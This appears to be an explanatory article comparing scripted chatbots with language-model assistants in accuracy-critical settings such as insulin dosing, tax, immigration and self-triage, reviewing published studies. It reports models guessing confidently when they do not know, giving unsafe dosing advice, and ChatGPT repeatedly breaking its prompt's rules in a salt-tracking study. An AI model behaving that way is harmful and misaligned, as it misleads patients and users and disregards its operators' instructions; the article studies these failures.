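# Replacing scripted assistants with language models where accuracy is critical

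## Scripted and generative assistants, and how each fails

A chatbot, or dialogue system, is a program that replies to a user's ordinary-language messages or button clicks. Tax offices, hospitals, banks and factories use chatbots to handle routine questions that would otherwise go to staff. The first, ELIZA, dates from 1966 and used a small set of keywords and rules. Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues (2023) note in *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, a review of 122 studies, that many chatbots still work in a similar way.

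A scripted assistant, the older kind of chatbot, matches the user's words to one of a set of requests that developers have defined, then returns prewritten text or takes a preset action. In a generative assistant, a large language model (LLM) composes the reply when the user asks. An LLM is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Replacing a script with an LLM is riskiest in accuracy-critical tasks, where acting on a wrong or incomplete answer can harm someone's health, safety, finances or legal rights.

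### One question, two assistants

Accuracy is critical when choosing an insulin dose. Suppose a man with type 2 diabetes, who injects long-acting insulin once a day, types to his clinic's assistant, "190 again this morning. Can I take more insulin?" His blood glucose before breakfast was 190 milligrams per decilitre, and his target is below 130.

If the clinic runs a scripted assistant, the message goes first to an intent classifier. An intent is one request on the developers' list, and the classifier is a small model trained on example phrases for each. It scores the message against every intent, and "adjust dose" scores highest. Another component extracts the details, here the number 190, and puts them into slots, which work like the boxes on a form. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the approach behind the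 major commercial platforms. The program sends a prewritten question for each empty slot, such as "How many units do you take now?" or "Have you had any low readings this week?" When all the slots are full, the program applies a rule. It might add two units if the last three morning readings are all above the target, up to a maximum that the clinic has set. The reply is a template with a blank for the number.

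In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) gave 16 adults with type 2 diabetes a smart speaker to use at home, running a "rules based and deterministic" program. Each patient's clinician first approved a protocol with a starting dose, a target range for morning glucose and instructions for changing the dose. Every day the patient spoke a set phrase, reported the latest glucose reading and recent insulin use, and heard an updated dose. Half of these patients reached their optimal dose within 15 days. Among 16 others under ordinary care, fewer than half reached it in the eight weeks of the trial. Neither group had an episode of severe low blood sugar. The trial shows that a script can manage a narrow task with real stakes. But it was small, and because it compared the script with infrequent clinic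 visits, it doesn't show how an LLM would have done.

A user may phrase a question in a way nobody foresaw. Rasa's *Fallback and Human Handoff*, a guide for developers, describes what the assistant does when no intent scores above a set threshold (0.7 in the example configuration). The assistant shows its best guess and asks the user to confirm or reject it. If the user rejects it, the assistant asks them to rephrase. If the new message also scores low and the user rejects the second guess, the assistant gives up or passes the conversation to a person.

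A generative assistant needs no list of intents and no form. The model receives one long text, which opens with the system prompt. This contains the organisation's standing instructions, such as to help patients of this clinic and to answer only from the material provided. Usually, a search component also compares the man's message with a collection of documents, perhaps the clinic's insulin leaflets, and copies the closest matches into the text after the system prompt. His message follows. Adding retrieved passages in this way is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and it gives the model specialised material that its training may have lacked. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the British government's RAG system, which is built on the pages of the GOV.UK website.

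The model then writes the reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software picks one, often with some randomness. No step in this process looks up a dose. The man gets a correct answer, in friendlier words than a template would offer, if the right leaflet contains the clinic's rule, the search finds that leaflet, and the model's reply follows it. If the search brings back a leaflet about a different insulin, he may well get a wrong answer that reads just as smoothly.

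Healey, Lee and colleagues tested general-purpose models on a related question in *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia* (November 2026). In simulated messages, a caregiver reported that a child with type 1 diabetes had high glucose and asked what to do now. Rapid-acting insulin keeps working for several hours, so a second dose soon after the first can push glucose dangerously low. The researchers counted a potential safety failure whenever a reply recommended an immediate dose without an adequate warning about insulin already in the body. On the plain question, the rate ranged from 34.2% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to 98% for the ChatGPT consumer interface.

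Those figures cover replies that nobody acted on. Another LLM did most of the grading, though it agreed closely with a human reviewer. A real parent may also have a care plan that limits how often to dose. Still, a script with an empty box for "last dose" cannot reach its dosing rule until the user fills it in, though this protection only exists if the scriptwriter thought to include the box. Healey and colleagues want patient-facing systems to make a similar check for recent insulin before offering dosing advice.

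### What an organisation can read before launch

In late 2021, Blank and Osofsky interviewed US federal officials who ran or supported automated tools for explaining the law to the public (*Automated Agencies*, 2023). The officials said the agency vets every question and response. Lawyers take part, and drafting new content can be slow and laborious. An agency can vet this way because the set of replies is finite. Nobody can read every filled-in version of a dosing template, but the rule that fills in the blank may be only a few lines long, and a tester can run it over the whole range of inputs.

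Nobody can read every reply a generative assistant might give. If a 100-word reply has just two acceptable choices at each word, a single question has 2^100 possible replies, about 1.3 × 10^30. The organisation can only sample replies to some questions and infer how the rest will turn out. The insulin study shows how that inference can go wrong. When Healey and colleagues added a phrase about a recent insulin dose or meal, potential safety failures became very rare in all four of the models they tested that way. A tester who included the phrase in every question would have concluded that the models were safe.

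An organisation that replaces a scripted assistant with a language model gains two kinds of conversational freedom. Input freedom is the range of inputs the assistant accepts, and output freedom is the range of replies it can produce. The organisation can grant each separately, and only output freedom prevents it from reading every reply in advance.

The Interactive Tax Assistant of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) allows little freedom in either input or output. The user picks one of a few dozen topics and answers set questions. Emma, the US immigration agency's virtual assistant, lets people type whatever they like but returns fixed text. Bocklisch and colleagues allow more freedom in the input but also keep the output fixed. In their system, an LLM reads the conversation and translates it into short commands, and ordinary program logic carries out the commands and replies from templates.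 If the assistant has just asked "Are you traveling in economy class?" and the user types "sadly", the LLM issues a command that records a yes. An intent classifier that sees only that word has little chance of recognizing the answer. Optionally, an LLM can also reword the template to suit the conversation, though the developers warn that the rewording may not keep the exact meaning. This option adds a little output freedom and some of the sampling problem.

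A clinic could also use the opposite combination, collecting readings through a rigid form and having a model write the explanation it sends back. GOV.UK Chat allows considerable freedom in both input and output, since people type freely and a model writes the answer.

### Failures users notice and failures they miss

A visible failure is one the user notices, such as "I don't understand", a dead end or an obviously irrelevant reply. A silent error is a wrong or incomplete answer that the user accepts as correct. Whether an error is silent depends on the user as much as on the text. A nurse might immediately catch a dosing mistake that a newly diagnosed patient would follow.

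Kernan Freire, Wang and Niforatos (2024) built both kinds of assistant for factory work and found that their test users did better with the LLM. In *Chatbots in Knowledge-Intensive Contexts*, they also raise the central worry about replacing scripts, which is that the LLM's "additional degrees of freedom" may have unforeseen consequences. They argue that the worst an intent-based system can do when it fails is misunderstand, which is "usually obvious to the users". An LLM could instead hallucinate, stating as fact something that neither its sources nor the world supports, and the answer could look plausible. An operator given a believable but wrong machine setting has no reason to check the manual, as they would after reading "Sorry, I didn't get that".

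The harm from a mistake also depends on who else might catch it. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, a review from October 2026, distinguishes tools for clinicians from tools for patients. Clinicians who check a tool's output catch most invented content before it does harm, but nothing catches it in the patient-facing systems that the paper covers. Those systems give advice on insulin doses and on what to do when blood sugar falls too low.

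The claim about scripts, though, is too favorable. Blank and Osofsky imagined a permanent resident who wants to care for a sick relative abroad, and asked Emma whether permanent residents can leave the United States for eight months. Emma's scripted answer was that travel of less than a year usually does not affect permanent resident status. This is true, but an absence of more than six months can break the continuous residence that an applicant for citizenship must show, and the warning about that was several clicks away. Emma's software had classified the question under permanent residency and returned the text for that topic, whereas a lawyer would probably have asked what the person was planning.

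The Interactive Tax Assistant made a similar error for a car salesman, also hypothetical, who wants to deduct the cost of a business degree. After a handful of yes-or-no questions, it returned an unqualified answer that the cost was deductible. But the IRS has contested such deductions in court, winning some cases and losing others, and the tool's answer would not bind the agency in an audit.

Vetting did not prevent either error, since both came from approved material. The eight-month answer shows that a response can mislead the person who asked even when each sentence in it has passed review. One official overlooked this possibility, telling Blank and Osofsky that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate" and that the tool could only pick the wrong topic.

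Scripts also fail silently in other ways. A message can match the wrong intent with a high score, so the fallback never starts. Rasa's *Confidence and Fallback Intents* describes the score as a rough measure of how closely the message resembles the training examples, not a true probability of being right. If our diabetic patient also takes a mealtime insulin and is asking about that one, the script for long-acting insulin may give him a reply that looks correct. Scripted text also goes out of date, and an official in the federal interviews found it easier to update guidance after an active change than to notice guidance that had gone stale without one.

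Both designs make silent errors, so they differ more in how an organisation can find and fix them. A scripted error sits in one piece of text or one rule. Two law professors could find Emma's by typing a question, anyone could reproduce it, and an editor could correct it for every later user. A generative error may appear under one phrasing of a question and disappear under another. But a scripted error reaches everybody who triggers it for as long as nobody checks, and by 2020 Emma had answered more than 35 million inquiries. The usual measures do little to reveal such errors. Agencies track how often a tool returns "I don't know", which counts only visible failures. The immigration agency reported a 93% success rate for Emma in English, and the eight-month answer would presumably have counted as a success.

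### Why organisations want to switch

Failures that users can see still cause problems, and scripted assistants can produce many of them. The US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) audited an IRS chatbot that gives only preprogrammed replies about unpaid tax and missing returns. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) reports that the chatbot failed to recognise, or answered insufficiently, 44 of the 53 terms (83%) that auditors typed. "Debit Card" brought back the opening menu, and some terms returned programming code. Because the auditors chose the terms, the 83% is not an estimate of how often real taxpayers failed to get a useful answer. The auditors also followed 206 paths through the prepared menus and judged that 29 responses needed improvement, with problems including a broken link and a form without instructions.

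An organisation can miss failures that are obvious to its users. The chatbot ended with a two-question survey on whether the information had helped, but TIGTA found that the IRS neither collected nor reviewed the responses.

The obvious remedy is to add more script, but this gets harder as the script grows. People describe their situation rather than naming a task, so "I lost my wallet" might call for blocking a card or replacing one. Bocklisch and colleagues, whose company sells such software, report that developers lose track of intents once there are several hundred, and that adding one can change how the classifier sorts messages it used to handle correctly. Kernan Freire and colleagues spent significantly more time getting their intent-based assistant to work reliably than on the LLM version.

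When Britain put GOV.UK Chat into its government app, the responsible department said that some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day and that the tool could deal with up to half of the queries, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. That may be optimistic, since the immigration agency launched Emma partly to relieve its call centres and call volumes did not fall substantially. But phone lines do need relief. Blank and Osofsky cite a news report from January 2022 that put a taxpayer's chance of getting a call to the IRS answered at one in nine. Someone who gets no answer from the chatbot and then cannot get through by phone may guess, and a guess about tax or insulin can be as wrong as anything an LLM produces.

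GOV.UK Chat went ahead despite the risk of silent error. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) acknowledges that the assistant can make mistakes. Its answers include links to GOV.UK pages so that people can check them. Readers who follow the links may notice an error they would otherwise have missed, but those who trust the answer have little reason to click.

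## What direct comparisons of the two have found

The clearest way to find out what an organisation gains or loses by switching is to build the same assistant twice, once as a script and once with an LLM. If both versions serve similar people and use the same information, any difference in results probably comes from the technology. Few researchers have done this for tasks where mistakes matter, and most of the evidence comes from three small studies.

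Kernan Freire and colleagues gave students tasks that a factory worker might do with an assistant, such as finding the instructions for a test run or recording the solution to a problem. In *Conversational Assistants to support Heart Failure Patients* (2025), Tayal, Salunke and colleagues had hospital patients ask how much salt was in their food, because people with heart failure must watch their salt intake closely. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of Woebot, an app that guides people through short exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy.

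| Study | Users | Older version | Generative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernan Freire and colleagues | About 50 design students, in two groups | Intent classifier, forms and set replies, built with Rasa | GPT-3.5 with retrieved documents |
| Tayal and colleagues | 20 patients, each using both versions | Small language model to read the question, then rules, a food database and templates | GPT-4 with the same database and a prompt |
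| Campellone and colleagues | 160 adults, split at random | Rules-based Woebot | Woebot with some replies written by text-davinci-003 |

All three models belong to generations that OpenAI launched in 2022 and 2023, so their error rates are not a reliable guide to those of a late-2026 model. The researchers' choice of measures matters more now, because an organisation running its own comparison could easily make the same mistakes.

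### Understanding what people mean

In all three studies, the generative version was better at handling the way people talk. The most direct measure comes from Woebot, an app that asks what is troubling the user, restates the problem and asks whether the restatement is right. Users confirmed 286 of 292 restatements (98%) from the generative version and 178 of 258 (69%) from the rules-based one. Both figures may be somewhat too high, because agreeing takes less effort than correcting. But users are the best judges of what they meant, and the gap is large.

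In the salt study, both versions needed to know the food, how it was cooked and how much of it there was. Patients gave amounts in forkfuls, described a hot dog as the size of a cellphone, or asked about three inches of bacon. The narrower in-house system recorded the weight correctly 29 times out of 85, and the ChatGPT version 59 times out of 64. Speech recognition errors in noisy hospital rooms account for 18 of the in-house system's 56 mistakes, and the system itself caused the other 38.

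Its developers had reason to expect better results. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Monitoring Salt Content in Food*, Tayal, Di Eugenio and colleagues (2024) trained the underlying model on conversations they had generated from templates, because no real ones existed. On test conversations generated the same way, the model got every detail right about 85% of the time. Unlike many of the patients, the simulated users gave weights in standard units.

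In the factory study, one student using the scripted, intent-based version found it annoying to have to rephrase things, and a conversation that took a wrong turn sometimes had to start again. The median student in the LLM group reported finishing all eight tasks, compared with seven in the script group. The LLM group was also faster, averaging 301 seconds against 376, though the difference could be due to chance. The script had some advantages, since it offered buttons with suggested replies and could show pictures of a procedure.

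### Whether the answers were right

Understanding a question is only half of answering it, and just one of the three studies checked the other half.

The factory study counted a task as complete when a student ticked a box. Nobody checked the settings or instructions that the assistant returned against the manual, and the students did not have to act on them. Students would presumably leave the box empty after a visible failure but tick it after an error they did not notice, so the measure favors whichever assistant makes more unnoticed errors. Kernan Freire and colleagues call the work a preliminary step and leave the risk of hallucinated information to later research.

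Campellone and colleagues had two team members review each of the 2,207 replies their model generated, and no reply broke the trial's rules. This puts an upper limit on the true failure rate but doesn't show that it is zero. A reply passed if it gave no medical advice or diagnosis, used no offensive language and did not answer an off-topic question, even if it was a poor reply. When a user mentioned only being hungover, the app answered that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The reviewers marked this as undesired, but it passed. Campellone and colleagues all worked for Woebot Health, which makes the app, so the same company wrote the rules, built the product and graded it.

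Tayal and colleagues found that the ChatGPT version gave the correct salt value less often than the in-house system, 24% of the time against 37%, even though it was much better at interpreting quantities. It also gave a value of any kind less often, in 62% of tasks against 84%. Sometimes it gave only a word such as "low" or "high", which the researchers did not count as completing the task. It repeatedly told patients that a food was missing from its data.

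The scoring may have favoured the in-house system. A food database can hold many entries that fit a vague description, with different amounts of salt. For example, a patient's question about sliced ham might match three entries, with 900, 1,100 and 1,300 milligrams of sodium per 100 grams. The in-house system always takes the first entry that contains the required keywords, and the researchers treated the first matching entry as the correct answer. The in-house system was therefore marked right whenever it understood the patient and did the arithmetic properly, while ChatGPT could be marked wrong for choosing the second entry, even if that choice was just as reasonable. Tayal and colleagues applied the rule to both systems for consistency, and acknowledge that they could not tell which data ChatGPT had used or how it reached its figures. They could have accepted any matching entry, or asked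 a dietitian to judge the answers without knowing which system had produced them. It is not known how much of the 13-point gap would have remained under either method.

The in-house system was more accurate than ChatGPT, but it may also have misled people more often. It gave a value in 84% of tasks and the right value in 37%, so it seems to have given a wrong value in about 47%. The same subtraction gives 38% for ChatGPT. These estimates are rough, because the researchers excluded speech errors from the accuracy figures but may not have excluded them from the figures for how often a value was given. Wrong values can mislead people because they may go unnoticed, whereas people can see when a value is missing.

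The in-house system's default portion size probably contributed. When the system could not work out the portion, it assumed 100 grams, which the developers describe as a fail-safe that raised the completion rate. Someone asking about a 300-gram plate of food would then get a third of the true figure, and might not realize it unless the reply stated the assumption.

The in-house design made its mistakes easier to trace. The researchers could sort them by cause, including 27 missed details, nine misidentified foods and five arithmetic errors, which helps in working out how to fix each kind. They could not do the same for ChatGPT's mistakes.

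### What user ratings measure

Organisations often judge a chatbot by asking people whether they liked it, and all three studies did some of this. The factory students rated the LLM above the script for both usability (59.85 against 44.85 out of 100) and dependability (0.88 against 0.25 on a scale from −3 to 3). But they had no way of knowing whether the LLM's answers were true. One wrote, "Whatever instructions it gives me, I understood them well and believed it," which would be worrying from an operator setting up a real machine.

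Even as a measure of experience, the comparison is weak. Kernan Freire and colleagues tested the script in August 2022 and the LLM in November 2023, and ChatGPT came out in between. By the second test, many students had probably spent a year learning how to talk to an LLM, which may have helped them or raised their expectations. The researchers also report inconsistent group sizes. They recruited 55 people and removed five, and their statistical tests fit a total of 50, but the reported groups of 17 and 35 add up to 52. This error is unlikely to overturn the result. In *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (2024), the team took an LLM version to eight operators and five managers at two factories, but relied on interviews and written comments.

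In the salt study, 11 patients preferred the in-house system and nine preferred ChatGPT. Thirteen of the 20 preferred whichever system they tried first. Either split could be due to chance. Those who preferred the in-house system praised its quick, precise answers, while those who preferred ChatGPT liked its clear questions and detailed explanations. All the patients who completed the survey found the system helpful, although both versions gave the right number less than half the time.

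Users also rated the two versions of Woebot about equally. Average satisfaction was 23.5 for the generative version and 24 for the rules-based one, and users' sense of a bond with the app was the same in both groups. Yet the rules-based version misread nearly a third of people's problems, and users told it so, while the generative version misread almost none. The trial was too small to rule out a modest difference in ratings. People with the rules-based version exchanged more messages with it, 342 on average against 267, which could mean that they were more engaged or that they spent longer correcting it. Only 34% of them correctly identified which version they had, so many may have thought they were talking to the generative one.

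Ratings sometimes clearly favour the LLM. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) compares two versions of a simulated child for training helpline volunteers, one rule-based and one with an LLM built in. Participants' attitude scores averaged 0.86 for the LLM version and 0.13 for the rule-based one. Seeming natural is part of a simulated child's purpose, but in a benefits adviser it is only a convenience and may make a wrong answer more convincing.

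*PersonaCUABench* (2026) illustrates why a rating taken at the end of a conversation is weak evidence. AI agents carried out tasks on websites for simulated users, who were played by another model. When an agent had failed at an action, the users still gave it 3.55 out of 5 on delivery. After they checked what had happened on the site, the rating fell to 2.39. The drop overstates the problem because some of the agents counted as failing had stopped at a draft at the user's request, and simulated users may not react as real ones do. The experiment collected no second rating for answers that only gave information, because checking those would have meant reading the cited pages, a step that GOV.UK Chat also leaves to its users.

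An organisation can't tell whether a high trust score is good or bad until it has measured the chatbot's accuracy separately. In the experiments reported in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people answered questions with help from a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Those who trusted it more did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong.

Users also do not reliably notice which of two assistants is less accurate. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) compared a university's own chatbot with ChatGPT, both running on GPT-4o. On 50 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the university's chatbot gave 25 hallucinated answers and ChatGPT gave 19. Students and staff trusted the university's chatbot no less than ChatGPT. With only 50 questions, the gap could be due to chance, but the trust scores did not indicate how often either system was wrong.

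### How much the model wrote

The generative assistant did well in Woebot and badly in the salt study, and a likely reason is that the two models were given very different tasks. Woebot's users never dealt with the LLM directly. One classifier withheld messages from the model if they suggested that the user might harm themselves or someone else, and a second rejected off-topic messages. The model replied within a fixed exercise, and other software checked the format of each reply and searched it for banned words. Much of the model's task was to restate what the user had just written, so its input already contained most of what it needed for a correct reply.

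ChatGPT ran the whole salt conversation, choosing the questions, finding the food in the data, doing the sums and wording the answer. Only a prompt held it in place, and it often broke the prompt's rules:

- The limit was 40 words, and replies averaged 54.5.
- It was supposed to ask one question at a time, but asked several in about 7% of its turns.
- The prompt told it not to mention the data file to patients, and it did so in 38.5% of its utterances.

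One assistant once asked about the colour of a bell pepper, which doesn't affect the salt content. It gave a tenth of its values in grams and most of the rest in milligrams, so a patient who misses the change of unit will be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

These two studies can't settle the point because they also differ in their users, task and model. *Less Is More* (2026) offers a tighter comparison from a different field, static analysis (examining program code without running it). The researchers gave four models 20 tasks, three times each. In one arm the model generated its output directly, and in another it produced a structured intermediate form. The structured form gave more correct results with every model. The share of correct results rose from 43.3% to 58.3% for the largest model and from 30% to 55% for another large model. The two small models each gained at most five percentage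 points.

The small models failed differently with the structured form, however. With direct generation, everything the smallest Llama model wrote ran, but only 30% of the results were correct, so about 70% of attempts gave a wrong result with no warning. With the structured form, only 53% of attempts ran and 35% gave a correct result, so about 18% gave a wrong result with no warning. The share of correct answers alone would show a five-point gain and miss the steep fall in silent errors, while the share of attempts that ran would make the system look much worse.

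### Comparisons with newer models

Researchers comparing language models from 2025 with scripted assistants have tested separate products rather than two versions of the same assistant. Most of this work concerns self-triage, in which a person with symptoms decides whether to go to an emergency department, see a doctor or stay at home.

*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, September 2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the rule-based symptom checker of NHS 111, the English health service's advice line, on ten invented cases. Each got nine right. The symptom checker missed an emergency, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can destroy sight, and recommended a call with a nurse. Both LLMs sent a patient with a kidney infection to the emergency department when a family doctor could have treated it. The symptom checker asked between eight and 22 questions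 in the cases that it did not flag on its first page, whereas GPT-5 asked one question in the whole test and Gemini asked none. In two cases, Gemini also offered several courses of action, so a patient could have picked the least urgent. The equal scores are very weak evidence of equal accuracy, because nine out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%, and one doctor wrote the cases, set the correct answers and ran each test once. The difference in errors is worth following up, since the symptom checker underestimated the urgency of a case and the LLMs overestimated it.

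*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, run in March 2024 with an older version of ChatGPT, that measured what people decided after getting advice. The 600 participants, all in Germany, read a real patient's description of symptoms and chose a level of care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom app that does not rely on an LLM, and chose again. Correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada and went from 54.8% to 54.2% with ChatGPT. The gap came largely from minor complaints that needed no doctor, for which correct decisions rose from 13.1% to 36.9% with Ada and fell from 16.3% to 8.1% with ChatGPT. Participants saw only results that the researchers had obtained for them, so the trial did not test the LLM's main advantage, which is that people can explain themselves in their own words.

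The researchers had picked Ada because it was among the best symptom apps, and that choice affects the comparison because apps vary widely in accuracy. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, found accuracies from 11.5% to 90% for individual apps and from 57.8% to 76% for LLMs. Laypeople with no help averaged between 47.3% and 62.4%. An LLM could therefore be much more accurate than one scripted app and much less accurate than another, and some apps would do worse than laypeople with no help. Of the 19 studies, 17 had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one respect, often because they used textbook cases that are tidier than real complaints.

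Newer models do not seem to have closed the gap with the best apps. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.2, on 45 real cases, ten times each, and found no overall improvement with newer releases. The most accurate was o1-mini, an early reasoning model, at 74%. GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on was wrong in 217 of 450 attempts, and in all but one of these it recommended more urgent care than the patient needed. Such errors crowd waiting rooms but are much less dangerous than recommending care that is not urgent enough. Only two of the cases were emergencies, so the study is a poor test of whether a model misses them. The prompt also asked for an immediate classification, whereas a model in conversation might have asked a question first.

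The more recent *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, tested three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the best answers, but all three models sometimes recommended less urgent care than the case required, particularly in acute, high-risk situations. The study did not test a scripted assistant, so it cannot show whether one would have made the same errors.

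Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom checkers*, argue that written cases are not enough to establish accuracy. They want researchers to recruit people at home in advance and have them record their symptoms and the care they use as episodes occur. There is even less evidence about users' health outcomes for assistants based on language models. A meta-analysis from December 2025, *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, found that rule-based chatbots modestly reduce symptoms of depression, but that the trials of LLM-based chatbots so far were too small to support a firm conclusion.

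## Errors within a single answer

Researchers who check an assistant's answers usually mark each one right or wrong, but two assistants with the same score can fail in different ways. One might make up a deadline, while another might give the correct deadline but leave out an exception that applies to the user. These mistakes have different causes, and a check that catches one can miss the other.

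### Why models make things up

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as Kalai was born in the autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such answers partly to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text, and partly to the later training that turns it into a useful assistant.

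During pretraining, a model is trained on so many examples of correct spelling that it seldom misspells a word. Birthdays follow no pattern, so it can only learn them one by one. Einstein's will have come up many times, but if someone's birthday came up once or never, the model can still produce a believable date because it has learned what a birthday looks like. Kalai and colleagues prove that this causes errors even when every statement in the training text is true. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once can be used to estimate how many are missing from the text, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

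The proof compares writing statements with judging them. A language model gives every possible statement a probability, so it can also judge statements by counting each one as true when its probability is above a cut-off. The proof considers how often these judgments are wrong on a set of statements, half of them true and half false. As long as there are many more ways to be wrong than right, the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when judging. For facts that the model had no chance to learn, its judgments are wrong nearly half the time, so nearly everything it writes about them will be wrong.

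A clinic's phone number, the reference number of a tax form and the correct setting for one machine are like a birthday in that they can't be worked out from other facts. A general model's training data probably contains thousands of explanations of what insulin does, but not a particular clinic's dosing limit. When the model makes something up, it is therefore likely to be one of the local details that people most need from an organisation's own assistant.

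Besides missing facts, errors can come from mistakes in the training text, which a model can repeat, and some models are bad at a particular task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

Hallucination is avoidable in principle. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it had a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. A scripted assistant with a fallback message is close to such a program. An LLM could also abstain, or say "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that LLMs rarely do so because of how tests are scored.

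Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. Guessing can therefore raise a score but never lower it, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

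A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − k(1 − p). This is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k):

| Points lost for a wrong answer (k) | Confidence needed before answering pays |
|---|---|
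| 0 | Any |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses k = 9 points, a model that is 80% sure should abstain, because answering would score 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1 point on average.

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to state such a penalty in their instructions, so that one model can abstain more or less often as the task requires. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a wrong answer does, but they consider this impractical for a general benchmark, since the harm depends on the application and the users. An organisation replacing a single assistant knows both, so it can decide how readily the new one should abstain.

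The argument about scoring is plausible but less secure than the mathematical argument about pretraining. It relies on reasoning about incentives and a review of benchmarks, and no experiment in the paper shows that models guess less when trained under different scoring.

Asking a model the same question again sometimes exposes an invented answer. If it gives three different birthdays for one person, at least two must be wrong. But a model can repeat the same mistake every time, so a consistent answer still needs checking against a source.

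### How often current models guess

Three of the four people who wrote that paper worked at OpenAI, and 14 months later the company's best model still guessed more than half the time. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model based on AA-Omniscience, its benchmark of factual questions on a broad range of topics. The rates below for OpenAI's models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

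| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions, if the model gets 60 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 |

The hallucination rate is the share of questions on which the model guessed instead of declining to answer, counting only the questions it did not answer correctly. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. To show how the two differ, the last column of the table assumes that every model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly.

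Models differ in how much they know, so a lower hallucination rate does not always mean fewer wrong answers. Out of 100 questions, a model that gets 90 right and guesses on 59% of the rest gives about six wrong answers, while one that gets ten right and guesses on 11% of the rest gives about ten. In September 2026 the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, while the most accurate model answered 67% of the questions correctly. An organisation needs to know both the hallucination rate and the accuracy, and an upgrade can improve one while worsening the other. Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on the firm's overall index but guessed almost three times as often.

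The benchmark penalises guessing. Its combined score falls for a wrong answer but not for a refusal, and Artificial Analysis sets the scale so that zero means equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This corresponds to k = 1, so answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence, a threshold that would be reckless for a question about insulin. The firm's overall index, a prominent leaderboard that developers like to top, also gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to not hallucinating, so abstaining now earns some credit there.

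These rates describe how models handle questions they cannot answer from what they know. An assistant that retrieves the right document should guess far less often, because the answer is in its input. The tendency to guess still matters when the search finds nothing useful, since the model can then either say so or guess.

### Correct statements with something missing

An answer can contain no false statement and still harm someone, as with Emma's reply about the eight-month absence. A team at Imperial College London ran into this problem in 2023 with Brisa, a chatbot for adults with asthma. *A text-based conversational agent for asthma support* (Cook, Peters and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team built Brisa and tested it with 150 people in three month-long waves.

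Brisa, a scripted assistant, calculated a person's risk of an asthma attack, tracked their symptoms and gave advice about triggers such as pets and cold weather. Two specialist doctors read every path through the script before patients saw it. ChatGPT became popular during the same months, and testers found Brisa repetitive and robotic by comparison. In the last wave, only 14 of the 52 people who completed the final survey said they would recommend it to a friend with asthma.

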